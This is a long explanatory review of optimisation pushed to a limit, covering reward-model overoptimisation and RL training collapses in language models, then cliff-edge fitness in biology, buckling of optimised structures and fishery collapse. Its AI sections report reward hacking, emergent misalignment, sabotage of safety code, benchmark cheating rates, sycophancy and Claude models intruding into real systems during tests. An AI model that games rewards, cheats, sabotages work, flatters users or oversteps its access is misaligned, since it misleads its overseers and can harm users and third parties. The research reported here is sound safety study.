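The classic measurements come from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022), which avoided the expense of human judges by treating the scores of a large "gold" reward model as the true reward. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and smaller proxy reward models learned from 90,000 of them. A policy with 1.2 billion parameters then optimised the proxy scores through either PPO or best-of-n sampling, which generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest score.

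The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell. Gao and colleagues plotted both against d, the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the initial one. KL divergence is a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, and for best-of-n it equals ln n − (n − 1)/n. They fitted the gold score with two formulas:

best-of-n: d (α − β d)

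reinforcement learning: d (α − β ln d)

Here α reflects how much the proxy helps at first, and β reflects how quickly its errors cancel that gain. The constants differ between the two methods. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted results they had not yet seen, up to n = 60,000.

The best-of-n formula peaks at d = α/(2β), and the reinforcement learning formula peaks where ln d = α/β − 1. The constants α and β cancel if we measure both distance and gain relative to their values at the peak.

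| Distance relative to the peak | Gain left, best-of-n | Gain left, reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 75% | 85% |
| 0.8 | 96% | 98% |
| 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 1.5 | 75% | 89% |
| 2 | 0% | 61% |

This curve is rounded at the top, with no cliff edge. Stopping a fifth short of the peak loses only 2 to 4 per cent of the gain, and going slightly past it loses about as little. If best-of-n peaked at n = 32, the policy would have to choose from about 60,000 answers before it lost the whole gain. Outside an experiment, however, developers have no gold score to show them that they have passed the peak.

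If the proxy equalled the true reward plus independent, normally distributed noise, a higher proxy score would always mean a higher true reward on average, though the true reward would rise by less than the proxy score. If the noise and the true reward had equal variances, the true reward would rise by half as much. Since the gold score fell, the proxy's errors must have had some other form, such as heavy tails or a concentration in unusual answers.

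Gao and colleagues found that a policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimisation than one with 1.2 billion, but its gold score peaked at almost the same distance. They compared only these two sizes, but their result differs from Pan and colleagues' finding that larger networks were often the ones that exploited a flawed reward.

### What more data buys

In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) used newer models to measure how the peak depends on the amount of preference data. Their gold model had 70 billion parameters, and they trained proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For each proxy, they found which n, up to 8,192, gave the highest gold score.

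The peak gain grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. If it were strictly proportional, 500 times as much data would raise it by only 40 per cent. The plain logarithm fitted almost as well, so the exact formula is uncertain, but the gain clearly grew more slowly than the number of comparisons or its square root. The pattern held when the researchers added noise that changed about a third of the labels.

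They explain this by noting that M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers. In their model, each answer's true reward is an independent draw from a bell curve, so the data give no information about answers outside them. The policy can do no better than choose the best relevant answer in the data, and the expected maximum of N such draws grows no faster than √(2 ln N) standard deviations. Separately, a policy with a KL divergence of K from the initial one can gain at most √(2K) standard deviations. The two limits match when K is about ln(pM), where p is the share of answers relevant to a given prompt. Ten times as much data therefore justifies only about 2.3 more units of KL divergence, and a designer who increases the optimisation pressure faster than that risks passing the peak.

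This helps locate the peak but not judge the danger beyond it, because a bell curve gives disastrous answers very little probability. *Optimizing the Score* illustrates how much that matters.

 

*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) presents a calculation with five possible outputs and no language model. One proxy gives high scores to two poor outputs that are rare at first. As best-of-n selection becomes stronger, the true reward rises from 0.31 to about 0.68 and then falls towards 0.10, because selection concentrates on a single poor output. How far the true reward can fall depends on how bad the proxy's highest-scoring output is, and this cannot be determined from a smooth curve fitted near the peak.

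Fresh feedback can temporarily reverse over-optimisation. In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026), the researchers repeatedly updated a proxy to match an expert model's scores. Each update restored the match, but training over-optimised the proxy again within 200 steps. A proxy that also learned from the expert's written comments withstood significantly more optimisation.

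### Rewards that a program can check

For mathematics and code, developers often use a "verifiable" reward, which a program calculates by checking an answer or running tests. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) counts these rewards as proxies too. Code can pass every test and still be wrong, and a correct final answer can follow from faulty reasoning.

*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) compared flawed checkers' scores with the true reward on a task where the model's explanations could be checked exactly. When the researchers trained a model with a flawed checker instead of the exact one, the checker's score ended at 0.940 on held-out examples, while the true reward fell from 0.731 to 0.667. In that run, the model learned to cite more items, about 7.5 per explanation instead of 6.0. In a second run, the true reward ended at 0.639. Another flawed checker rewarded only completeness.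 Its score ended at 0.974, while the true reward ended at 0.692.

These losses of 5 to 13 per cent over 150 training steps look like gradual declines rather than sudden drops. However, the flawed score did not reveal them, and one of the flaws the researchers tested did no harm. Knowing that a checker is imperfect is therefore not enough to predict whether training against it will lower the true reward.

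### Sudden collapses during training

Reinforcement learning can also ruin a language model abruptly, and when it does, the training reward itself usually falls. *Why Multi-Step Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Collapses and How Supervisory Signals Fix It* (2026) trained small models to call external tools over several steps. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the reward often dropped suddenly, while the KL divergence from the initial model jumped and stayed high.

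The main problem was that the model had begun to confuse the special markers that separate tool calls from ordinary text, not that it had lost its ability to do the tasks. Fragments of the markers appeared in the middle of its sentences. A tool call with a broken marker presumably fails however sensible its content, so there is a cliff edge like the one in the dial example, where a small change in the probability of one marker can eliminate the whole reward.

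Training this model on examples of correct tool use before reinforcement learning smoothed the curves. A newer model with 1.7 billion parameters still collapsed occasionally after the same preparation, but it reached a much higher reward before collapsing.

Other collapses begin with a loss of variety in the model's outputs. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide, tracks this through entropy, which measures how evenly a model spreads probability over possible next words. In a typical case, entropy falls from 0.4 to below 0.05, the model's attempts become identical, and the KL divergence spikes between steps 20 and 50.

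*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces the loss of variety in a model's answers to the training objective. Suppose a model gives one good answer 60 per cent of the time, an equally good one 20 per cent and a worthless one otherwise. A plain policy gradient update raises the score behind each good answer in proportion to its current probability, so the common answer's score rises three times as much as the rare one's. Over many updates, the rare answer can nearly disappear even though it is just as good.

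Clipping can make this worse. If an update can change a probability by at most 20 per cent of its value, a word with a probability of 1 per cent can rise only to 1.2 per cent, while a word at 90 per cent can rise almost to certainty. The guide therefore recommends raising the limit on increases to 28 per cent, along with adding an entropy bonus or using a smaller step size.

It also describes a later collapse, in which training looks stable for about 80 steps and then fails suddenly. It attributes this to a step size that stays at its maximum while entropy falls, and the remedy is to shrink the step size over time. This fits the calculation for the noisy dial, where the largest stable step shrinks as the policy becomes less random.

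### A boundary between settings

A small change to the reward can make training collapse. Developers who want shorter reasoning can give a bonus for brief correct answers and a penalty for long wrong ones. *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes* (2026) tested several penalty weights with GRPO. It counted a run as collapsed if the model's reasoning became very short and accuracy stayed at least 5 per cent below its peak for 200 steps or more. Every run with a penalty collapsed, even at a weight of 0.01.

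A likely reason is that GRPO usually divides the differences in reward between attempts at a problem by their standard deviation. If all the attempts are wrong, their rewards differ only through the length penalty. The division then cancels the penalty's weight, so a weight of 0.01 pushes the model towards short answers as hard as 0.10 does. Shorter reasoning leads to more wrong answers, and so to more groups in which every attempt is wrong.

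*Beyond Penalizing Mistakes* calls the result a sharp phase boundary. However, one run with no penalty and a different random starting point also collapsed midway through training. Removing the penalty makes collapse less likely but does not rule it out.

### Who can recover from a collapse

A model whose attempts are all identical has little chance of recovering by itself under GRPO, because GRPO learns from differences in reward and identical attempts earn identical rewards. The same problem can arise even when attempts differ, if the reward is too coarse to distinguish them. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, training on final outcomes alone gave no learning signal in 137 of 150 steps.

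An optimiser often cannot recover from a collapse in training, but engineers can return to a copy of the model saved before the collapse and continue with different settings. They mainly lose computing time. The remedies above prevent further collapses but do not repair a collapsed model.

Some collapses reverse without help. *Closing the Loop* (2026) studied language models that can pass text through the same layers several times, with a gate that controls when they stop. The models were trained on text in the ordinary way, without reinforcement learning. In three of four runs, the gate soon learned to stop after one pass almost every time. Two of these runs recovered by about step 1,000, while the third was still collapsed when it ended at step 2,267. Its loss at step 2,000 was 2.38, against 2.36 and 2.39 for the runs that had recovered, so anyone watching only the loss would have missed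 the collapse.

The training method also affects whether a policy recovers from a disturbance. In *Training instability in deep learning follows low-dimensional dynamical principles* (2026), a single spike in the step size permanently ruined PPO on the simulated HalfCheetah robot, while SAC and TD3 carried on from similar returns.

### Narrow training with broad effects

Training can also change a model's behaviour far outside the tasks it covers. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding examples in which the answer contained a security flaw and did not mention it. On a selection of questions unrelated to code, the fine-tuned model gave harmful or hostile answers about 20 per cent of the time, while the original gave none. They called this effect emergent misalignment. It disappeared when the training requests explained that the insecure code was for a class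 on computer security.

Researchers disagree about whether the change is abrupt. *Phase Transitions in Driven Informational Systems* (2026) treats abrupt changes as established, citing Turner and colleagues, who fine-tuned models through a very small set of added parameters. They found that the models learned a direction for misalignment within a narrow window of training steps.

*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) also produced misalignment through narrow fine-tuning, but found no reproducible jump in the model's internal representations that predicted when the misalignment would begin. The effect was highly sensitive to minor features of the training data. A few well-behaved examples at first seemed to remove the misalignment almost immediately, but this depended largely on response length. After the researchers evened out the lengths, they could still make models misaligned and then aligned again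 over repeated cycles. This suggests that developers can undo the shift, but that it can easily return.

An Anthropic study published in November 2025 looked for the effect in training more like a developer's own. The researchers gave a model information about ways to cheat on coding tasks, then used reinforcement learning on real training tasks that allowed such cheating. As the model learned to cheat, it also scored higher on tests of wider misalignment. When it worked on code for AI safety research, it tried to sabotage the work 12 per cent of the time.

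Rogero (2026) reports in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* that further training on human feedback removed the misbehaviour from casual chats but not from more complex tasks. A developer who tested only chats would have thought the problem was fixed. A more successful remedy was inoculation prompting, in which developers tell the model during training that cheating is acceptable. The model still learns to cheat, but cheating no longer breaks its instructions, much as the security class made insecure code legitimate in Betley and colleagues' experiment. Rogero notes that inoculation prompting has known gaps and that it is poorly understood why it works.

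A behaviour can appear suddenly in training even if the landscape has no cliff. Suppose cheating earns a reward of 1 and everything else earns 0. Under a plain policy gradient with small, fixed steps, the probability p of cheating grows at a rate proportional to p²(1 − p)². The rise from 1 to 10 per cent then takes about 3.6 times as many steps as the rise from 10 to 90 per cent. Someone who checks only occasionally may see almost no cheating for a long time and then find the model cheating most of the time. If wider misalignment follows cheating, it will also seem to appear suddenly.

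The slow beginning may explain why cheating is sometimes hard to produce. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes training on about 750 coding problems with 26 types of exploit. Qwen models learned to cheat very slowly unless explicitly asked to look for exploits. GPT-OSS models generalised cheating across problems much more readily after fine-tuning on examples, so results from one model family may not carry over to another.

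### Failures that developers found in their own models

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), ChatGPT also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. The update combined several changes, including better use of memory, fresher data and an added reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

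Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. Such a shift may need little extra weight. Suppose a flattering answer scores 1 point more than a frank one on user ratings and 0.5 points less on the main signal. The flattering answer scores higher overall once ratings make up more than a third of the total reward. At 30 per cent, optimisation still favours the frank answer. At 35 per cent, it favours the flattering one, and stronger optimisation will favour it more and more.

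OpenAI's tests before the release generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, and no test before deployment measured sycophancy. OpenAI released the update anyway and later called this the wrong decision. OpenAI's earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback. User ratings were part of both the reward and the evidence for release, so a flaw in the ratings could affect both the training and the decision to release.

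The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday the problem was clear, and OpenAI changed the model's system prompt that night to reduce the harm. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Restoring the model was easier than reversing any decisions users had made on its advice, and ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time.

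Other failures build up slowly. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) explains why successive models mentioned goblins and gremlins increasingly often. After the release of GPT-5.1, the use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175 per cent. The main source was a reward for an optional "Nerdy" personality, which tended to score answers higher if they mentioned such creatures. That personality produced 2.5 per cent of responses but 66.7 per cent of goblin mentions, or about 78 times as many mentions per response as the rest of ChatGPT.

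The habit of mentioning goblins spread to answers without the personality, and some of those answers became training data for later models. OpenAI retired the personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered the data. But GPT-5.5 had already started training, and it mentioned goblins even more often than its predecessor. The drift was gradual and harmless, but it lasted for months because removing the reward did not undo what later models had already learned from earlier models' answers.

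A slow change is easier to reverse when developers find it before release. *CheatBench* (Phan, Yang et al., 2026) reports that Anthropic rolled back a training run after its agents had learned to address reviewers their instructions never mentioned and to add excessive disclaimers to exploit a reward for honesty.

### Current rates of rule-breaking

Language models increasingly work as agents that use tools and carry out long tasks. In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan published the rates at which they cheated across 25 test scenarios. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, at 0.8 per cent. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 both cheated in 4.1 per cent of cases. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reports that the highest rates in its comparison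 were 62.8 per cent for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash and 50.9 per cent for Grok 4.7.

CheatBench, which Phan and colleagues published in September, gives higher figures for the three models that appear in both tests.

| Model | Gray Swan | CheatBench |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% | 11.2% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% | 75% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% | 77.9% |

Nearly every CheatBench task gives the agent a reason to think it should work honestly and a clue about how to cheat. In one, an agent has to design a protein so that a manager can assess its skill, and a leftover log shows where a colleague's designs are. The agent cheats if it opens the designs, not if it only finds the log. After seven failed attempts, Claude Opus 5 wrote that it should not look at the designs, then opened the file in its next action.

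Cheating rates depend heavily on the circumstances. Muse Spark 1.3 cheated in 41.6 per cent of cases with its developer's own software for running agents and in 96.6 per cent with a general-purpose alternative. In a chess task, changing one sentence of the instructions sharply reduced cheating. A model's behaviour can therefore change a great deal without further training, so a low rate in one setting gives limited assurance about another.

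An agent can break a rule without going over a cliff edge. If it reads a colleague's file in a test, it gains an unearned score, but nobody is much worse off than if it had never run. A cheating rate measures how often an agent breaks the rule, not how much harm results. Even at a low rate, though, an agent is likely to cheat at least once if it has enough opportunities. If it cheated at 0.8 per cent of opportunities, independently each time, the probability of its cheating at least once in 100 opportunities would be 55 per cent. At 4.1 per cent, the probability would be over 98 per cent.

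The consequences of breaking the rule can also change while the agent's behaviour stays the same. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests. Anthropic had switched off the models' cyber safeguards for the tests, and a mistake in another organisation's test environment had left the models connected to the internet. The same attacks would have harmed nobody in a sealed environment, whereas these intrusions could not be undone by restoring an earlier version of the model.

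Anthropic later acknowledged that its pre-release audits had not revealed misalignment this severe. It has since added tests for these behaviours, including a deliberately misconfigured security exercise that has no permitted solution. It has also renewed its efforts to fix or remove training tasks that reward misbehaviour.

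## Animals, structures and fisheries pushed to a limit

Natural selection, structural design and commercial fishing have all pushed systems towards limits that researchers have since measured. They differ in whether the errors that push a system past its limit also affect the process that sets how close to the limit it operates. They do in natural selection, which acts on animals whose bodies already differ by chance from what their genes favour. They may not in structural design, where an engineer's calculation can assume a flawless structure, or in fishing, where a fishery can keep landing a full catch while its stock collapses.

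### Traits that stop short of the peak

In 1968 the biologist M. D. Mountford showed that the most common litter size in guinea pigs was not the one with the most surviving young. Litter size varies by chance around the size a mother's genes favour. Mountford suggested that very large litters lose so many young that mothers leave more descendants if their genes favour a size slightly below the one with the most surviving young. Biologists call this the cliff-edge hypothesis.

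Vercken, Wellenreuther and colleagues (2012), in *Don't Fall Off the Adaptation Cliff*, turned the idea into a general model. An individual has a phenotype fitness, w, which is its rate of reproduction divided by its rate of death, given the trait it actually has. A set of genes has a genotype fitness, F, which is the average of w over all the individuals those genes produce. If the genes favour a trait value g and chance adds normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ, then

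F(g) = ∫ w(l) G(l, g, σ) dl

where l runs over the possible trait values and G is the bell curve centred on g. The expected reward on the noisy dial is the same kind of average, with the policy's aim in place of g.

Vercken and colleagues prove that when two populations compete for the same limited resources, the one with the higher F replaces the other. Selection therefore ends at the peak of F, not at the peak of w. The two peaks coincide if w is symmetrical or there is no noise. Otherwise, the peak of F usually lies on the side of w's peak where w falls more gently. The researchers applied the model to three traits.

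| Trait | Best value for an individual | Best value for a genotype | Fitted σ | Match with observations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Litter size in guinea pigs | 2 to 3 | 3.05 | 1.14 | Distributions differ by less than 3.5% |
| Wing patch length in a damselfly | 17.52 mm | 16.93 mm | 2 mm | Distributions differ by less than 17% |
| Size of a human airway relative to the one it branches from | 0.7937 | 0.8504 | 0.2 | Model reproduces the observed mean of 0.8470 |

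Male damselflies with larger dark wing patches attract more females but also more birds. Their fitness falls faster above the best patch length than below it, so the best genotype codes for a patch 0.59 mm shorter than that length. In the lung, narrow branches make air hard to move, and wide ones leave less room for the air sacs. Fitness falls faster on the narrow side, and the best genotype has branches wider than the individual optimum, with 3.3 times less resistance but 2.4 times the volume. In guinea pigs, fitness dropped more steeply below a litter size of two, whereas Mountford's explanation relied on losses in large litters.

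These matches are weaker evidence than they look, because Vercken and colleagues chose σ to fit the data each time. They had no figures on how litter size affects the death rate of guinea pig mothers, so they fitted that too. In the lung example, they adjusted σ until the model gave a single observed mean, which tests very little. Taken literally, a standard deviation of 0.2 around 0.85 would also mean that about 23 per cent of people have airways that get larger at each fork. A better test would be to measure the noise first, for instance among genetically identical animals, and then predict the average trait.

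The general argument does not depend on these fits, because selection can act only on individuals that chance has already altered. Genes that often produce individuals beyond the edge leave fewer copies, much as SARSA learned from its own random falls to take a detour. The same reasoning can apply within one animal's life. Vercken and colleagues cite a study by Martin and Huey, who showed that a reptile should keep its body somewhat cooler than the temperature at which it does best at any moment.

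### Human birth

In obstructed labour, a baby cannot pass through the birth canal, usually because its head or shoulders are too large for the mother's pelvis. This happens in 3 to 6 per cent of births worldwide and is often fatal without medical care, yet selection has not widened the pelvis enough to prevent it. *Cliff-edge model of obstetric selection in humans* (Mitteroecker, Huttegger and colleagues, 2016) offers an explanation based on D, the size of the baby minus the size of the canal. In the model, fitness rises with D because larger newborns survive better and a narrower pelvis better supports the organs above it. When D exceeds zero, the baby no longer fits and fitness drops to zero.

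Suppose fitness rises by 0.1 for each standard deviation of D, up to a maximum of 1 at the edge. This is the dial with a noise of 0.1 and a reward of 0 beyond the edge, so the margin formula gives

Φ(a) / φ(a) = 10

and a is about 1.7. The best average is therefore 1.7 standard deviations short of the edge, and 4.5 per cent of births still fall beyond it. A slope of 0.05 gives 2 per cent and a slope of 0.13 gives 6 per cent, so even weak selection for larger babies or narrower canals could account for the rates that doctors report.

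Halving the standard deviation of D would move the best average closer to the edge, so the share of births beyond it would fall only from 4.5 to about 2 per cent. Changing the value given to births beyond the edge would have a larger effect. Under selection, a death in childbirth counts as 0 descendants. If each obstructed birth counted as −10 instead, the best average would leave only 0.3 per cent of births beyond the edge.

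So an optimiser whose outcomes include the noise will keep a margin, but only as large as its own measure of success justifies. Awais Aftab's essay *Schizophrenia Is the Price We Pay for Minds Poised Near the Edge* quotes the psychiatrist Randolph Nesse making this point about disease. In Nesse's view, selection settles traits at the level that passes on the most genes, even if another level would keep more people healthy.

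A second version of the birth model includes men, who share many of the relevant genes but never give birth. Their fitness keeps rising past the edge. The best average for both sexes then moves to 1.2 standard deviations short of the edge, and the share of obstructed births rises to 11.1 per cent. A neural network also uses the same parameters in many situations. If only some situations have an edge, the others can move the policy closer to it.

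Grossman (2017), an obstetrician, objected to the model in *Are human heads getting larger?* because D leaves out soft tissue, and obesity can obstruct a birth even if the pelvis is wide enough. Grossman also doubted that there is a sharp edge, because a woman who pushes for longer is more likely to deliver the baby, but the baby is also more likely to be injured. A gentler drop would still favour a margin as long as fitness fell faster on that side than on the other, but the exact figures above would no longer hold.

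Caesarean sections save mothers and babies who would once have died, so Mitteroecker and colleagues used the model to predict that several decades of regular use had raised the rate of mismatch by 10 to 20 per cent of its previous level. Watson, Frémondière and colleagues (2026) compared Swiss births from 1896 to 1939 with French births from 2011 to 2013 and found that the share at risk of a mismatch rose from 0.05 to 14.6 per cent. KLI's *New Publication* (2026), a notice from a research institute whose president co-wrote the study, calls this strong empirical support.

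The share rose, as the model predicted, but the almost 300-fold increase is far larger than predicted and far larger than genes are likely to cause in about four generations. The study also compared two countries whose diets and medical practices may have differed. The Swiss figure is well below the 2 to 6 per cent that the model was built to explain, although the two measures may not be equivalent.

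Evidence from other species is more favourable. Grunstra (2026), in *Humans are not unique*, reviewed birth difficulties in placental mammals and found them in many groups, including wild populations. Babies too large for the birth canal are especially common in species with large, well-developed young. *Comparative primate analysis shows that humans are not unique* found that macaques, squirrel monkeys and bushbabies have a fit about as tight as the human one, or tighter. But a tight fit need not cause many deaths. Japanese macaques also have one, yet Grunstra cites a group of 112 females in which no mother died in childbirth in 27 years.

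The environment can also change faster than selection can adjust the margin. Mitteroecker and colleagues describe women with a small pelvis who grew up in poor countries and later moved to the United States. These women face a marked risk of obstructed labour, apparently because a richer diet makes their babies larger. A policy could similarly lose its margin if conditions after deployment differ from those in training.

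### Schizophrenia and a barely detectable slope

Nesse applied the cliff-edge idea to mental illness in *Cliff-edged fitness functions and the persistence of schizophrenia* (2004). Schizophrenia affects about 1 per cent of people and reduces the number of children they have, yet it has not disappeared. Nesse proposed that selection for social and mental abilities had pushed the average person close to a point where the system fails. He compared this to racehorses, which breeders selected for speed until the cannon bone in the leg became long, light and easy to break.

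In *The cliff edge model of the evolution of schizophrenia*, Mitteroecker and Merola (2024) calculated how strong selection toward the threshold would have to be to balance the losses beyond it. Suppose 1 per cent of people are past the threshold and have half as many children as everyone else. The bell curve's height at the threshold is 0.0267, so a small shift of the whole population toward it moves people over at a rate of 0.0267 of the population per standard deviation. Each of them loses half of normal fitness, so the loss averaged over the population is 0.0133 per standard deviation. To balance it, the other 99 per cent must gain 0.0135 per standard deviation, which is less than a tenth of the average strength of selection that biologists have measured for other animal traits.

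A very small incentive can therefore hold an average near an edge when few individuals fall over it. But anyone can calculate such a slope for any disease from its prevalence and its effect on fertility, so the result shows only that weak selection would be enough, not that it has occurred.

There is little direct evidence for the cliff-edge explanation of schizophrenia. In a study of more than 32,000 people in the UK Biobank, a large health database, Escott-Price and colleagues found that those with a higher genetic risk of schizophrenia had very slightly more children. They thought the effect too small to explain why the illness persists, whereas Mitteroecker and Merola regard it as about the right size. Aftab's follow-up, *The evolutionary genetics of schizophrenia*, reports that later genetic studies have cast doubt on earlier signs that selection once favoured the risk genes. The explanation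 also requires a specific trait whose benefits grow and then collapse. Nesse cannot identify one and has set the explanation aside for now.

Birth is the better guide to trained policies because its edge is at least physically clear. It suggests training can produce a margin without anyone specifying it, if the noise is present during training and a fall over the edge is penalised in full. Selection also had an advantage that few developers have. Evidence about the edge could accumulate over a vast number of lives, because each fall killed individuals but left the rest of the population to reproduce.

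### Why least-weight structures fail suddenly

Engineers can choose a design by calculation before any real structure has failed. In 1972 J. M. T. Thompson argued in "Optimization as a generator of structural instability" that optimising a design could itself create instability, and he developed the argument with Giles Hunt in 1974. A thin-walled column can fail by bowing along its whole length or by rippling in its walls. If the weight is fixed, material used to prevent one failure can't be used to prevent the other, so the strongest design on paper is often the one in which both failures occur at the same load.

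Bushnell (1981), in *Buckling of Shells*, uses a model by the engineer A. van der Neut to explain why this is dangerous. In the model, two flat strips called flanges carry a column's load, and a web holds them apart. A rippled flange can still carry load, but it has only 41 per cent of its original stiffness against further compression. If only one flange has rippled, the column's resistance to bowing falls to 58 per cent of its original value.

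If the column would bow only at three times the load that makes the flanges ripple, it could still carry about 1.2 times the rippling load with 41 per cent of its stiffness left. It would stay up, and the ripples would serve as a warning. If the bowing and rippling loads are equal, rippling removes at least 42 per cent of the column's stiffness just when the column needs all of it, so it collapses at once.

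Real flanges are also slightly wavy from the start. The waves grow under load and gradually reduce the stiffness, so the column bows before it reaches the ideal load. Bushnell reports that the reduction is greatest for designs in which the two loads coincide. Thompson and two colleagues found the same pattern in experiments on plastic panels that they had deliberately made with small waves.

A formula from the engineer Warner Koiter's theory describes how quickly small flaws reduce strength in one common kind of buckling:

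actual load / ideal load ≈ 1 − 3 (−b/4)^(1/3) δ^(2/3)

Here δ is the size of a flaw of the most damaging shape, divided by the wall's thickness. The number b describes how a perfect structure behaves just after it buckles. If b is negative, the structure can carry less load the more it deforms. With b = −1, a flaw of a thousandth of the thickness reduces the strength by 1.9 per cent, and a flaw of a hundredth reduces it by 8.8 per cent, so making the structure ten times more precisely cuts the loss of strength by a factor of less than five.

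The shape of an optimised structure may be reasonable even if its calculated strength is far too high. Bushnell cites calculations by Crawford and Hedgepeth, who allowed for flaws when they optimised lattice columns and sandwich panels. They found no great penalty for the usual practice of making the two loads equal. In van der Neut's column, small flaws moved the best design slightly away from equal loads, and larger flaws moved it back. Bushnell adds that engineers must in any case allow a margin on the load.

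Another approach is to change what lies beyond the edge. Ferrari and Sigmund (2025), in *Optimization of the initial post-buckling response of trusses and frames*, note that designs optimised for stiffness often have slender parts that reach their critical loads together. Ordinary constraints on buckling raise the load at which this happens but do not control what follows. Ferrari and Sigmund describe the load a perfect structure can carry once it starts to buckle as

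λ₁ (1 + αξ + βξ²)

where λ₁ is the load at which it buckles and ξ measures how far it has deformed. They keep α close to zero and require β to be above a positive minimum, so the load rises after buckling instead of falling. In their computed examples, this made the optimised frames less sensitive to flaws. The equivalent for a policy would be to make a mistake less costly, for instance by giving a robot a soft place to fall.

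### How far below the ideal load shells collapse

Thin shells can have coinciding failures even if nobody has optimised them. When a thin cylinder is under compression from its ends, the theoretical stress at which it buckles is about

0.6 × stiffness of the material × thickness / radius

This value is the same for many different wave patterns, as Bushnell explains, so nearly any small dent contains one that the load will amplify. Tests of real cylinders therefore give scattered results, often far below the theoretical value, and the gap widens as the wall gets thinner relative to the radius.

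Designers deal with this by multiplying the theoretical load by a knockdown factor. A guide that NASA published in 1968 set the factor near the bottom of the test results, using the formula

1 − 0.901 (1 − e^(−√(R/t)/16))

where R is the radius and t the thickness. The factor is 0.58 if the radius is 100 times the thickness, 0.32 at 500 times and 0.22 at 1,000 times. In the last case, the designer gives up 78 per cent of the theoretical strength. Most of that strength was never available in a real shell, but a well-made one may be much stronger than the guide allows. *A Hybrid Gaussian Process-Extreme Gradient Boosting Machine Learning Framework* (2026) describes more recent statistical methods that choose the factor from the expected flaws and a target level of reliability.

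Rejecting shells with large dents might keep more of the strength. Yang and Schneider (2026), in *The Origin of Imperfection Sensitivity in the Buckling of Cylindrical Shells*, tested this idea in a computer model of a cylinder with a single smooth dent. They varied the dent's depth and width and calculated how far the cylinder's ends could move toward each other before the shell buckled.

With the dent's width held fixed, a shell compressed to 54.0 per cent of the theoretical limit survived a dent of any depth. At 54.1 per cent, it buckled if the dent was about as deep as the wall was thick, but survived shallower and deeper dents. With the depth fixed at one wall thickness and the compression at 50 per cent, the shell buckled only for dents in a narrow range of widths. This happens because a change in the dent can change which instability comes first. No obvious single measure of size ranked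 the dents by harm, so an inspector who rejected only the largest ones could pass the most dangerous.

The noise in these cases came from manufacturing, and the idealised calculation left it out. Engineers accounted for it later, after crushing test cylinders, and sometimes after a real structure failed. In 1972 a 38-metre steel water tower in Belgium collapsed while it was being filled for the first time.

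A policy trained in a simulator without noise may similarly use up its margin against several limits at once, as the boundary theorem suggests for limits that reduce the achievable reward. Its score in the simulator may greatly overstate how well it will work in practice. The analogy with buckling is closest where one failure weakens the defence against another. Rippling makes a column bow because both failures depend on the same stiffness, but a policy's limits need not be linked in this way. A robot that is low on battery and close to a wall has two small margins, but hitting the wall does not drain the battery.

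### The largest constant catch

Fish stocks can have an edge even without flaws or noise. In the standard logistic model, a stock of N fish changes at the rate

dN/dt = r N (1 − N/K) − H

where r is the growth rate of a small stock, K is the largest stock the environment can support and H is a constant yearly catch. Growth is slow when there are few fish to breed and when the sea is nearly full, and it is fastest at N = K/2, where it equals rK/4. With r = 0.4 and K = 1,000, the largest catch that growth can replace is 100 a year.

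For a smaller catch, growth equals the catch at two stock sizes:

N = (K/2) (1 ± √(1 − 4H/(rK)))

With a catch of 90, growth equals the catch when the stock is 658 or 342. The larger value is stable, because a stock above it shrinks and a stock slightly below it grows. The smaller value is a tipping point, below which the catch exceeds growth and the stock falls to zero. As the catch rises towards 100, the two values move together and merge at 500. A stock of 500 then cannot survive even a small loss unless the catch falls.

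| Constant catch | Stable stock | Tipping point | Largest sudden loss the stock survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 500 | 500 | None |
| 99 | 550 | 450 | 18% |
| 90 | 658 | 342 | 48% |
| 75 | 750 | 250 | 67% |

Giving up 1 per cent of the catch leaves a gap of 100 fish between the stable stock and the tipping point, and giving up 10 per cent leaves a gap of 316. In general, the gap is K times the square root of the share of the catch given up. A small reduction in the catch creates a large buffer because growth barely changes near its peak. Small errors in a proxy reward cause little loss near a smooth peak for the same reason. On the dial, the reward rises in a straight line up to the edge, so each unit of margin lowers the reward by the same amount.

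The buffer protects against a bad year much better than against a wrong estimate of growth. If the true r is 0.35, the largest sustainable catch is 87.5, and a constant catch of 90 eventually wipes out the stock, whatever its starting size. A 10 per cent margin on the catch protects against overestimating r by at most about 11 per cent.

The catch itself gives no warning either. Suppose a fleet takes 110 a year from a full stock of 1,000. The stock falls by 110 a year at first, but by only 10 a year when it reaches 500, so it could appear to be stabilising. The decline then speeds up again, and the last fish disappear after about 40 years. The fleet lands 110 every year until then, so an optimiser that saw only the catch would have no reason to stop.

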